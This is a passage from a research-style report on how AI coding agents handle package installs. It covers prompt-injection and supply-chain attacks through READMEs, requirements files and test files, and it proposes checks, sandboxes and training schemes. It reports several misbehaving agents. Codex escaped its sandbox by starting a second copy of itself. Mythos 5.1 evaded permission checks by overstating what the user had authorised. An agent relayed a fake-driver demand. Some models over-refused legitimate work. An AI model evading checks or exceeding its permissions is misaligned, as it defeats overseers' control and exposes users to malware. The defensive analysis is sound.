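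In a larger comparison, which Bagmar and Saraf cite, Singla and colleagues examined 117,062 changes to projects' dependencies. Agents chose a version with a known weakness in 2.46% of their changes, compared with 1.64% for people.

The source scenarios also had little variety. Each repeated the same test ten times with one project and one server, which measures how consistently an agent handles that project but not how it would handle a different one. The server on the internet had a throwaway address from a public service, an obvious warning sign that a real attacker could avoid. Copilot CLI might not have scored perfectly in that scenario if the address had looked more trustworthy.

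Bagmar and Saraf also ran only a few harmless projects as a control. No agent raised a false alarm on them, but the paper describes no control with a genuine company server. An agent that rejected every unfamiliar server would have scored perfectly on the source scenarios but been useless to many companies. Sonnet's refusals in Copilot CLI could have come from such a blanket rule. Opus had better grounds for its refusals in the runs where it opened the package and found the code that searched for keys.

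All the models in the experiment now have successors, and nobody seems to have repeated it with the newer models. In the closest later study, *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid data-stealing code in 20 real projects and tested mainly Codex with GPT-5.4. The attack succeeded in 24.9% of runs when the user asked the agent to prepare the project, 45.5% when they asked it to run the tests, and 8.6% when they asked it to fix a bug. As in *SkillHarm*, GPT-5.4 was easier to attack in Codex than in OpenCode.

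The differences between tasks suggest that Bagmar and Saraf's rates may not apply to other kinds of work. In the axios project, the agent noticed a suspicious install script during setup and warned the user before running it. When the user instead asked it to run the tests, the agent read a doctored test file in the same project, treated it as part of the job and ran it without comment.

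## How an agent should handle a request to install software

Telling an agent to be careful helps less than telling it what to check. Bagmar and Saraf tested increasingly detailed warnings on the three GPT models in Codex, using a project whose list of requirements pointed to an untrusted server. Without a warning, the models caught the server in none of 15 runs. With a general instruction to be careful about security, they caught it in 33%. That may not be an improvement, because the same models caught it in 9 of 30 runs (30%) without a warning in the main experiment. An instruction to verify names and sources raised the rate to 87%, and one that mentioned added servers raised it to 93%.

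None of these warnings made the models question a version with a known weakness. An instruction to check versions helped at least Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caught the problem in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10. These tests were small, but they suggest that a useful procedure has to spell out each question. Together, the proposals by Bagmar and Saraf, Anthropic and the makers of package tools give an agent five things to find out before any of a package's code can run: who is asking for the install, whether the name is the intended one, where the package comes from, how old it is and who owns it, and whether the version is known to be unsafe.

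### What to find out before anything runs

An install request may come from the user, the project's documentation or something the agent found while working, such as an error message. A request to set up a project covers installing the packages it needs, but not obviously adding a package server, changing the agent's settings or turning off a protection.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a strict version of this rule in the automatic check that reviews Claude Code's actions. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The check still let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model behind the check identified the danger but treated a loosely related remark as consent. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, says an approval must name both the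 action and the detail that makes it dangerous. By that standard, "install whatever it needs" would not cover a server the user has never heard of.

The agent can check whether the package name is the intended one by comparing the install command with the project's code, its dependency list and the developer's own site. As the Clerk case showed, it should also look for evidence that the same developer controls the package in the registry.

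For sources, Bagmar and Saraf propose a ranking.

| Source | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| PyPI | Install, and warn about known weaknesses |
| TestPyPI, a separate server for trial uploads | Warn |
| A private registry that is already configured | Install without comment |
| An unknown server that the command or project adds | Block until the user confirms |
| Any server without an encrypted connection | Block |

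For the ranking to work, the setting that makes a server count as configured must come from the user or their company. If being named in a project's README were enough, the ranking would protect nobody. Package tools have begun to make the same distinction. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how pnpm, an alternative to npm, stopped a project's own files from redirecting the user's credentials. Bagmar and Saraf write that no agent or package tool applies the whole ranking, though npm 12 now applies a small part of it. According to GitHub, npm 12 refuses dependencies that come from a Git project or a web address instead of a registry, unless the developer allows them.

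An agent needs to check the age of both the package and the version. The package's age can reveal a name that an attacker has just claimed. The version's age matters in cases like the bad Cline release, which was a new version of an established package under its usual owner. Neither check can rule out malware completely. The malicious dependency in PromptMink, for example, had been on npm for almost five months when it was added to openpaw-graveyard.

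A lookup would have caught that dependency, so the last question should cover known malware as well as known weaknesses, both in the package and in everything it brings in. Nesbitt reports that Composer, the package tool for PHP, now checks a malware list by default, and that the Python installer uv offers such a check as a setting. If a project specifies a vulnerable version, the agent should tell the user before installing it. It shouldn't silently substitute another version, because the developer may need the old one for compatibility.

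If the answers are satisfactory, the agent can install the package and report what it did. If it has to run code that nobody can vouch for, it should run it in isolation, away from passwords and keys. It should ask the user when they are likely to know a missing fact, such as whether a server belongs to their company. It should refuse when it finds evidence of harm, for example a match on a malware list or code that collects keys.

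### A check that runs before the command

Bagmar and Saraf turned much of this into a program of about 400 lines for Claude Code. The harness runs the program whenever the agent is about to use Python's installer, and the program can block the command before any of the package's code runs. It makes seven checks:

1. Is the name suspiciously close to that of a popular package?
2. Does the package exist on PyPI?
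3. Did its first release come out less than 30 days ago?
4. Does the command use an untrusted server?
5. Does a list of requirements contain a hidden server or an unsafe version?
6. Does the command replace the installer's settings file?
7. Does OSV, the public database, list a weakness in the requested version?

The vulnerability check warns only if a fixed version exists, and it reports the lowest fixed version. The program gives the agent its reasons but never rewrites a command itself. The agent can then correct the command or consult the user.

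The program stopped 10 of the 11 attacks that Bagmar and Saraf tried. It missed the error message that recommended an extra package, because the package was a real one on PyPI and passed all the program's checks. Every agent had caught this attack from its context, but the program can't detect where the agent got the package's name.

The program caught the vulnerable versions, which no agent had caught before installing them. An old version number looks unremarkable, so a model may not look it up, whereas the program looks up every one. The program and the best agent each caught 10 of 11 attacks but missed different ones, which is a good reason to use both.

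The score is generous because Bagmar and Saraf built the program to catch these attacks. The program covers only Python and misses installation methods that don't name a package in the command. Bagmar and Saraf did not test it against attackers who know its rules and try to work around them.

The name and source checks wrongly flagged five of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI. Each of the five has a name one character away from another real package's, such as tomli and toml. The other checks weren't tested this way, but the age check would presumably flag every new package, harmless or not.

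Bagmar and Saraf also recommend a review after each install. In ten runs where Sonnet 4.6 had installed a malicious package, it found the problem every time a user asked for a quick security review. A review at that stage limits the damage but doesn't replace the earlier check.

### YUL and the newest release

An agent can also add a package to a project's dependency list for someone to install later. YUL, which Sharma and colleagues published in November 2026, checks these entries as well as install commands. When an agent tries to save an entry, YUL looks up the package in its registry. It blocks the change if the package doesn't exist or if the entry excludes the newest release, then reports the problem so that the agent can try again.

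Sharma and colleagues tested YUL on 60 programming tasks from six package systems. They ran each task three times with YUL and three times without it, in both Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for a total of 720 runs. With YUL on, Opus first specified an outdated package version in 42 runs and ended on the newest release in 39 of them. DeepSeek started with an outdated version in 54 runs and ended on the newest release in 52 of them.

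YUL had the largest effect on GitHub Actions, a system for running automated jobs in which projects reuse steps that other people wrote. Without YUL, both agents specified an old version from memory in all 30 runs. In the runs that YUL corrected, the agents replaced it with the identifier of one exact set of changes, which also prevents anyone from swapping the code later.

In two of the five failures, DeepSeek rejected YUL's correction as a suspected prompt injection. It flagged YUL's messages as possible injections in 11 runs in total, usually when YUL recommended a version newer than the model's training data, while Opus never did so. Claude Code instructs its model to treat messages from such checks as coming from the user, whereas OpenCode passed the message on as an ordinary tool error. A model trained to distrust instructions in tool output needs a way to recognise a genuine safety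 check.

These results are good evidence that a harness can correct an agent's choices. They are much weaker evidence about malware, because the closest test was a single demonstration with a nonexistent package. The user told Claude Code to add the package without looking it up, and YUL blocked it.

YUL's rule can also do harm when a criminal takes over a package and publishes a malicious version, because that version is the newest and YUL would reject the safe one before it. For about eight hours in February, YUL would have steered an agent towards the bad Cline release. Sharma and colleagues quote similar advice, to "prefer the latest stable release", from the Open Source Security Foundation's guide for AI coding assistants.

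### Waiting before using a new release

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* recommends waiting a few days before adopting a new release, so that maintainers and scanners have time to find anything malicious. In its main example, from September 2025, an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into giving up his credentials and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. Together, these packages get more than two billion downloads a week. npm removed the bad versions after about two hours, so even a one-day wait would have avoided them.

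Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, cites William Woodruff's study of ten attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week. These were prominent attacks, and people probably notice malware in a popular package sooner than in an obscure one. According to an abstract for an October talk, published by OpenSSF (2026), nobody had yet done an evidence-based analysis of how long the wait should be. Default waits vary as a result.

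| Tool | Default wait for a new release |
|---|---|
| npm | None unless the user sets one |
| pnpm 11 and later | 1 day |
| Yarn 4, recent versions | About 1 day |
| pip and uv, for Python | None unless the user sets one |
| Dependabot, GitHub's update tool | 3 days |
| Snyk's automatic upgrades | 21 days |

The figures for npm, pnpm and Yarn come from JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours*. For Python, PyPA's *Announcement* says that pip 26.1 lets users set the wait in days, and pipx's *Dependency cooldown* describes how to set one for a single command or for a whole machine. The machine-wide setting suits agents better because the agent doesn't have to remember it, but the tool must be recent enough to support it. Nesbitt mentions an old version of pnpm that ignored the setting, whereas npm 12 and pnpm 12 report an error if they don't recognise a setting.

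Scanners can check a new release immediately, so they can still catch malware if everyone else waits and fewer people run the release and notice something wrong. StepSecurity flagged the Cline release after 14 minutes. A more serious drawback is that waiting can delay a security fix. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) says that security updates skip the wait for this reason.

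The same exception could reconcile waiting with YUL. An agent could choose the newest release that is older than the waiting period, and take a later one only if it fixes a published vulnerability. The exception should require that the vulnerability be listed in a public database, because an attacker can call any release a security fix.

GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against malware that stays dormant. Waiting would not have stopped PromptMink or the skills whose linked pages stayed harmless for weeks.

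### Allow-lists and install-time code

An allow-list blocks everything that nobody has approved. A company can enforce one by running its own package registry and putting only approved packages in it. npm 12 uses an allow-list to decide which install scripts to run. According to npm, each install ends with a list of the packages whose scripts were skipped. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) says developers can then approve the packages they trust and deny the rest.

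The list of approved npm install scripts protects a developer only if someone thinks about each approval. When a setup fails because npm skipped a script, an agent trying to finish the job could simply approve the script. It should first find out why the package needs the script, and treat the approval as a new decision to install software. The list is also part of the project, so a project copied from a stranger may already include the stranger's approvals.

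GitHub also recommends lock files, which record the exact version of every dependency. They make repeated installs predictable, but if a bad package is recorded, later installs will include it too. An agent should therefore check a package before first adding it to the file.

### Sandboxes and the defaults of coding agents

Claude Code now starts interactive sessions on every plan with its automatic check on. By default, the check allows the agent to install packages that a project's own files declare. It blocks commands that download a program and run it immediately. It also blocks installs that bypass a company's registry, if someone has told it about the registry.

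The exception for declared packages is practical, because otherwise most project setups would raise an alarm. But Bagmar and Saraf put some of their attacks in the files that declare packages. When Claude Code sends an action to the check, Claude Code leaves out the contents of files the agent has read, so that hostile text can't influence the decision. The check therefore presumably can't detect a server hidden in a list of requirements. A program that reads the list, like Bagmar and Saraf's, would cover this gap.

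Codex has a preset that asks before using the network. Bagmar and Saraf ran Codex, Copilot CLI and Cursor with approval requests switched off, so their experiment doesn't show how those products behave by default. They found that, in June, none of the four harnesses automatically checked whether a package existed, came from a trusted registry or had a known weakness.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Installing software in one is awkward because the installer needs the network. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, since they must be configured for each new need. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox start with no network access. The agent names the sites a command needs, and if the check approves them, only that command can reach them. A package that ran code during installation would then have trouble sending stolen keys to an unlisted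 site.

The sandbox protects only against what the package does inside it, so the package could still steal keys later if someone runs the finished program with full access. The agent must also be unable to remove the restriction itself. In the Downloads case, Codex did this by starting a second copy of itself outside its isolation. Claude Code's check blocks such steps by default.

### Fifty false alarms for each real one

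Suppose that one install in 10,000 is malicious and that a check flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Even if the check catches every malicious install, it will raise about 50 false alarms for each real one. If malicious installs were ten times rarer, it would raise about 500. The 0.5% matches Bagmar and Saraf's estimate, but the rate of malicious installs is just an illustration.

An agent that installed 20 packages a day would raise a false alarm every ten days on average and encounter a malicious package about every 500 days. An average npm package also brings in 79 dependencies. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of raising a false alarm, about a third of installs would raise at least one.

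Whether false alarms are tolerable depends on who deals with them. Claude Code's check sends its warnings to the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one more attempt. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions, the check's quick first step wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second step reduced this to 0.4% but also let more of the dangerous actions through.

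An install check could use the same arrangement. If the agent could dismiss nine in ten false alarms by checking the project's code and the registry, the user would get about five unnecessary questions for each necessary one. The agent would have to rely on facts that an attacker can't easily control, so a reassuring sentence in the README shouldn't be enough.

A waiting period also produces many refusals, but they cause less trouble. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, reports that his company's seven-day wait blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days. The ones he looked at were normal releases. Each refusal delayed a package by at most a week, and nobody had to judge whether the release was malicious.

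### Users who approve everything

Many users would not read even five questions carefully. Besides the 97% approval rate, Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off. About half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and many of these rules covered almost any command. An approval request can also mislead users, because they see only what it displays.

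These users need protection that works without their attention, such as blocks on known malware, waiting periods and sandboxes. The agent should rarely ask them questions, and should ask only what they alone can answer.

An agent could also list any doubtful installs in the plan it presents before starting work, when users seem more willing to disagree. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They may mostly be objecting to the proposed approach, so the figures don't show that they would notice a malicious package.

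### A harmless example

Suppose an employee asks an agent to set up a colleague's reporting tool. The README lists two packages. One is tomli, which reads settings files. The other is housecharts, a package invented for this example, which comes from a server that doesn't appear in the company's settings. The agent doesn't yet know that both packages are harmless.

The name check flags tomli because it is one letter away from toml. The agent confirms that the project's code uses tomli and that the package has been on PyPI for years under the same owner. In this example, its newest release is two days old. The project accepts older versions, so the agent chooses the previous release, finds no known weakness in it and installs it from PyPI without needing to ask the user anything.

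The agent can't settle the question about housecharts. The README is the only evidence that the server belongs to the company, and PyPI has no package of that name to compare. The user can probably find out, so the agent asks before downloading anything from the server:

> "The project's README includes an instruction to install a package called housecharts from a server that isn't in your company's settings. You didn't mention this server, and I can't tell who runs it. I haven't downloaded anything from it. Could you ask your colleague or your IT department whether it belongs to the company? I have installed the other package, tomli, from PyPI. I checked its name, owner and age and found no known weaknesses, but I haven't read its code. I used the previous release because the newest is only two days old."

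The message should also give the server's full address so that the IT department can check it. The message makes clear that the request came from the README. Writing "You need to install housecharts to continue" instead would turn a stranger's demand into the agent's own advice, much as OpenClaw did when it kept asking a user to install a fake driver. The agent also avoids calling tomli safe, because it has checked only a few facts about it.

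If the IT department confirms the address, the agent can install housecharts from that server. It should keep installing all other packages from PyPI, because the user approved only that one and the server might offer others under familiar names.

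## Training models to be suspicious of the right things

A harness can check a package before its code runs, but the agent still chooses what to install, what to look up and what to tell the user. Training could improve those choices. Bagmar and Saraf's experiments suggest that models have already learned many of the right checks but don't make them during an ordinary setup.

### Checks the models knew but didn't make

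Bagmar and Saraf gave the GPT models general warnings that didn't mention versions, and the models kept installing a vulnerable version of a package, even when one model remarked that it was "quite old". When told to check versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the vulnerability, refused to install the package and asked the user how to proceed. Bagmar and Saraf conclude that the model had the knowledge but needed a prompt to use it, although they tested this on only one package.

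The GPT models' rise from 0% to 93% in catching a hidden server is harder to interpret, because the strictest warning, to flag any package server other than PyPI, nearly gives away the answer. An agent could obey it by flagging every unfamiliar server, including a company's own, and the experiment did not test the warning on a project with a harmless private server. The result shows that the models can find a hidden server when they look for one, but not that they can tell whether it is hostile.

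Sonnet's security reviews after installation have a similar limitation. Sonnet identified the untrusted server and the package's suspicious code, which it could have found before installation by downloading and reading the package. But the user had also asked whether anything looked "off", which hints at a problem. Bagmar and Saraf report no reviews of harmless installations, so their results don't show how often Sonnet raises false alarms.

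They also reproduce one conversation in which Opus 4.8 installed tdqm, the harmless package with a misspelt name. When the user pointed out that it had not verified the package, the model listed the checks it had skipped, such as looking up the package on PyPI and asking whether the user meant tqdm. This is weaker evidence than the reviews, because models often agree when a user accuses them of a mistake. The list shows that Opus could describe the checks, but not that it doubted the name when it ran the command.

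Models catch bad names more often than bad servers. Bagmar and Saraf suggest, but have not tested, that this is because the training data contains more warnings about names. Another possible explanation is that a model has seen the correct spelling of a popular package many times, so a misspelling looks wrong even if the model has never read a warning about it, but nothing in a server's address reliably shows who owns it. Adding more warnings about servers to the training data might solve much of the problem if Bagmar and Saraf are right, but if the other explanation is right, models mainly need to learn to look things up.

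A developer could try to train the benefit of the warnings into a model by running the agent with a detailed warning, keeping the runs in which it behaved well, and training the model on those runs with the warning removed. The model should then behave as if the warning were always there. But it would also learn any faults the warning causes, such as a tendency to reject harmless servers.

### Ranking instructions by who gave them

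One training method already in use teaches a model to rank instructions by their source. Rules set by the product's developer usually come first, then the user's requests, then any text that a tool returns, such as a web page or a README.

The training uses conversations in which instructions conflict. For example, the user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an order to recommend a particular shop. A grader scores the model's answer on whether it followed the higher-ranking instruction, and the model is then adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. After many such conversations with different wordings, the model should give more weight to where an order came from than to how urgent or official it sounds. OpenAI has released IH-Challenge, a dataset for this kind of training.

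A model learns in training to rank instructions by their source, but it still reads its developer's rules, the user's request and a README as one sequence of text. The harness can label each part, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat them differently. Database software solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that text in a data field can't become a command.

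Ranking is a good defence against instructions unrelated to the user's task, such as jqwik's instruction to delete its tests and code. It helps much less when the harness gives the attacker's text a high rank. Codex loaded the AGENTS.md file from the Downloads folder as standing instructions, so a model that had learned the ranking perfectly would have had more reason to obey the file. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about skills, which users load because they want the agent to follow them.

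### Training on simulated attacks

Laboratories also expose models to attacks during training. OpenAI writes that early models often obeyed orders planted in web pages because their training had not included a hostile environment. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes how the company now provides one for the agent in Atlas, its web browser:

1. OpenAI trains a language model to act as the attacker. The attacker gets a reward when it finds an injection that works, including injections that take effect over a long series of steps.
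2. When the attacker discovers a new kind of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent to resist it.
3. OpenAI also uses records of the attacks to improve its monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and the other protections around the agent.

The agent's reward needs to depend on both finishing the user's task and not doing what the attacker wanted. An agent rewarded only for avoiding the attack could get a perfect score by doing nothing. But if the reward depended only on finishing the task, the agent would have no reason to avoid attacks that leave the task intact, as most malicious packages are designed to do. For example, an agent can still finish its task after installing an infostealer that also provides the promised function.

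OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the agent refuse, though it gives no rate. Most of the attacks try to get ChatGPT to send private information to a third party. If an attack does convince the agent, a separate check detects when information from the conversation is about to be sent out, and either asks the user about the transfer or blocks it. OpenAI compares this to a business that trains its customer service workers to recognise dishonest customers but also limits how much they can refund.

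This approach is harder to apply to installations. Users rarely want an agent to send their private information to a stranger, so both the model and the separate check can treat a request to do so as a warning sign. But setting up software often involves running a stranger's code, and the dangerous command may differ from the requested one only in the package name.

### What the published test results measure

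Developers publish the results of such training in system cards, reports on a model's abilities and safety. Several of Anthropic's cards from 2026 report low success rates for prompt injection. The news site The Decoder quotes results from a test by the security company Gray Swan and from Anthropic's own test of browser agents. Digital Applied (2026) quotes the results for coding agents from the June card.

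| Test | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Coding, with attacks that adapt to the model | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.09% |
| Coding, with attacks that adapt to the model | Claude Fable 5 | 0.41% |
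| Browser use, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0% |

Later models seem to have kept these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, calls it the company's most robust model yet on an external prompt injection benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the models in the table already have successors.

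Even after a result of 0% in the 129 browser scenarios, the true success rate of attacks could be a little over 2%, assuming the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks. The success rate also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with the safeguards.

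None of the figures in the table measures how often a model installs the wrong package or advises a user to install one. The Mythos 5.1 card divides its injection tests into coding, computer use and browser use. Some of the coding attacks may well end in an installation, but a combined rate can't show how the model handled those. The Mythos 5.2 card does include a test involving package registries, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as measuring the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public registries. This tests the model as a possible attacker rather than a victim, which is understandable after Mythos 5 uploaded malware to the real PyPI during a hacking exercise.

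A combined injection score is a poor guide to how a model handles installations, as Opus 4.8 shows. Attacks succeeded against it about 2% of the time in Anthropic's coding test, but in Bagmar and Saraf's tests in Copilot CLI, it usually failed to notice an untrusted server on the user's own machine. The harness explains part of the difference, but the tests also measure different abilities. An injection test usually measures whether a model follows instructions from someone other than the user, while most of Bagmar and Saraf's scenarios contained no instruction that conflicted with the user's request.

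### Judging claims as well as orders

A user who says "follow the README" wants the agent to carry out the README's instructions. Those instructions then have the user's authority, at least for ordinary setup steps, and a model that ignored them because they came from a file would fail at the task. Ranking instructions by their source can't settle whether the agent should follow them, because the user's request and the README call for the same actions.

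The agent needs to question the information in the instructions. An install command is worded as an order, but it also implies that the package's name, source and version are the right ones. The user's agreement to install the project's dependencies doesn't make these claims true, and the user may never have read them.

Suppose two projects have READMEs with the same instruction, in the same place, to install a private package from the company's server, and the user makes the same request for each project. The server address belongs to the company in one project and to an attacker in the other. A model that has learned to obey READMEs will install the malware, and one that has learned to resist them will fail to set up the genuine project. The model can handle both correctly only by finding out who owns the address.

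Models can improve at resisting orders without improving at judging claims. Mythos 5.1 has a record result against injections, but Anthropic reports that it is somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. This finding comes from a general audit of the model's behaviour, not from tests of installations, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 would trust a false README.

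Bagmar and Saraf's error-message scenario shows that models can also evaluate a claim. The agents rejected the extra package because it didn't fit the rest of the project, which would have been a sound reason even if the message had been an honest mistake. They were far less critical of a server named in the project's own files, perhaps because a server's address normally appears there.

OpenAI wants users to be able to trust an agent like a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", according to The Decoder. That goal fits this problem better than a low injection rate does, because a colleague setting up a project would follow its README and still ask about a strange server. OpenAI also advises users to give specific instructions instead of broad ones. That is sensible for email but has limited value for software, because someone who asks an agent to set up a project usually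 can't name the packages it should install.

### The cost of too much suspicion

Training that makes a model refuse more attacks can also make it refuse more legitimate work. Anthropic reports that, in tests on cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and ambiguous security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious ones least often. These tests concern users with bad intentions, not users whom someone else is deceiving. Still, they suggest that training may change a model's general willingness to act without making it much better at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones.

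Caution can also change during a task. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, lists "caution that builds up" among the model's behaviours.

A model could become too suspicious if attacks are much more common in its training data than in ordinary use, even if every example is realistic. Suppose that a warning sign, such as an unfamiliar server, is ten times as common in hostile projects as in harmless ones. If half of the training projects are hostile, a project with the sign has a 10 in 11 chance, or 91%, of being hostile. If only one project in 10,000 is hostile in ordinary use, as in the earlier example about false alarms, the chance is about 0.1%. A model that kept the expectations it formed in training would treat a harmless server as a very likely attack.

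If the training data were realistic, the model would meet one attack in 10,000 projects and learn very little about attacks. A developer could instead include many hostile projects and penalize needless refusals more heavily to offset the unrealistic proportion. It would also help to train the model to check for an attack at a much lower level of suspicion than it needs to refuse. For example, if the chance of an attack is 0.1%, the model should take a second to look up a package's owner rather than abandon the task.

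### What a suitable training set would need

The following is a proposal, not a description of what any laboratory does. It assumes the agent trains in simulated projects with package servers the developer controls, so its mistakes do no harm.

The projects should come in pairs that differ only in the facts that matter. Each project with a hostile private registry should be paired with one that has a harmless registry and almost the same README. In the harmless project, the company's settings might list the registry, or a simulated colleague might confirm it. The hostile registry should sometimes have a respectable address and the harmless one a strange address. Otherwise the model could learn to distrust strange addresses instead of checking who owns them. The pairs should also cover names, versions, owners and skills that require another program.

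The agent needs tools for finding the answer, such as registry records, a malware list and the developer's own site. Without them it can only learn to guess. It can't rely on memory, because new packages and weaknesses appear after training ends. Mythos 5.1 came out in September with knowledge up to June, so it couldn't have remembered a weakness published in July. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that registries offer a service that agents can use to check a package's reputation before installing it, much as browsers check web addresses against lists of dangerous sites. A training environment could simulate this service, which should sometimes return no information, since a real one wouldn't cover every package.

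In some projects the agent should be unable to find the answer, so that asking the user is the right choice. The grader has to distinguish necessary questions from ones the agent could have answered itself. The table gives one possible set of scores for a project that names an extra server.

| What the agent does | If the server is hostile | If the server is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Installs without comment | Largest penalty | Full credit only if it checked the server first |
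| Installs, then warns the user | Large penalty, slightly reduced for the warning | Small penalty |
| Asks a specific question before installing | Full credit | Full credit if only the user could answer, otherwise a small penalty |
| Refuses and gives accurate reasons | Full credit | Moderate penalty |
| Stops without an explanation | Partial credit | Large penalty |

A model that warns the user after installing malware should score better than one that says nothing. Bagmar and Saraf are right that a late warning doesn't prevent the attack, but if it earned no credit, a model could learn that there is no point in admitting a mistake, and the user would lose the chance to replace stolen keys quickly. The penalty for installing the malware must still be large enough that the model doesn't learn to install first and warn the user afterwards.

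The grader should determine what happened from the commands the agent ran and the packages on the simulated machine. The agent's account isn't enough, because a model can describe excellent checks it never made, as the tdqm conversation illustrates. The agent should also lose credit if it tells the user it verified a package when it only read the README.

What the agent tells the user needs to be scored separately from whether it avoids the malware. In a test by the security company Reco, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 got nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1%. Opus usually explained what was suspicious and why it had declined. Some of Fable's empty responses may have come from the separate safeguards around the model. Whatever the cause, a user who gets no explanation may assume that the agent has broken down and run the README's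 install command themselves, installing the malware that the agent avoided.

Some training tasks should not involve the agent installing anything, because an agent that learned only to avoid running malware itself could still pass it on to people. The user might ask where to download a program, and the simulated search results might include a convincing fake like the one that Bing's AI recommended for OpenClaw. The grader would check whether the agent linked to the genuine page, and whether it said so when it couldn't tell which page was genuine. The grader should also penalise an agent that passes on a stranger's demand as its own advice, as GPT-4o did with the fake driver.

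A reward for finishing the task can also encourage an agent to get around a protection. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and related behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and in them the model was trying to complete the user's task. The training set should therefore include harmless installations that a safety check blocks by mistake. The agent should get full credit for reporting the block and none for evading it, even if the evasion does no damage.

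The developer should keep at least one whole kind of attack out of training and use it only for testing. The warnings in Bagmar and Saraf's experiment helped only with the dangers they named, and training could be just as narrow. If a model trained on names and servers also gets better at questioning a fake prerequisite in a skill, it has probably learned something general about checking claims. If it doesn't, it has only learned to recognise more tricks. The final test should also use several harnesses, since the same model can behave very differently in each. It should include attackers who know how the developer trained the model, because defences usually weaken against attackers who adapt to them. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI has said prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.
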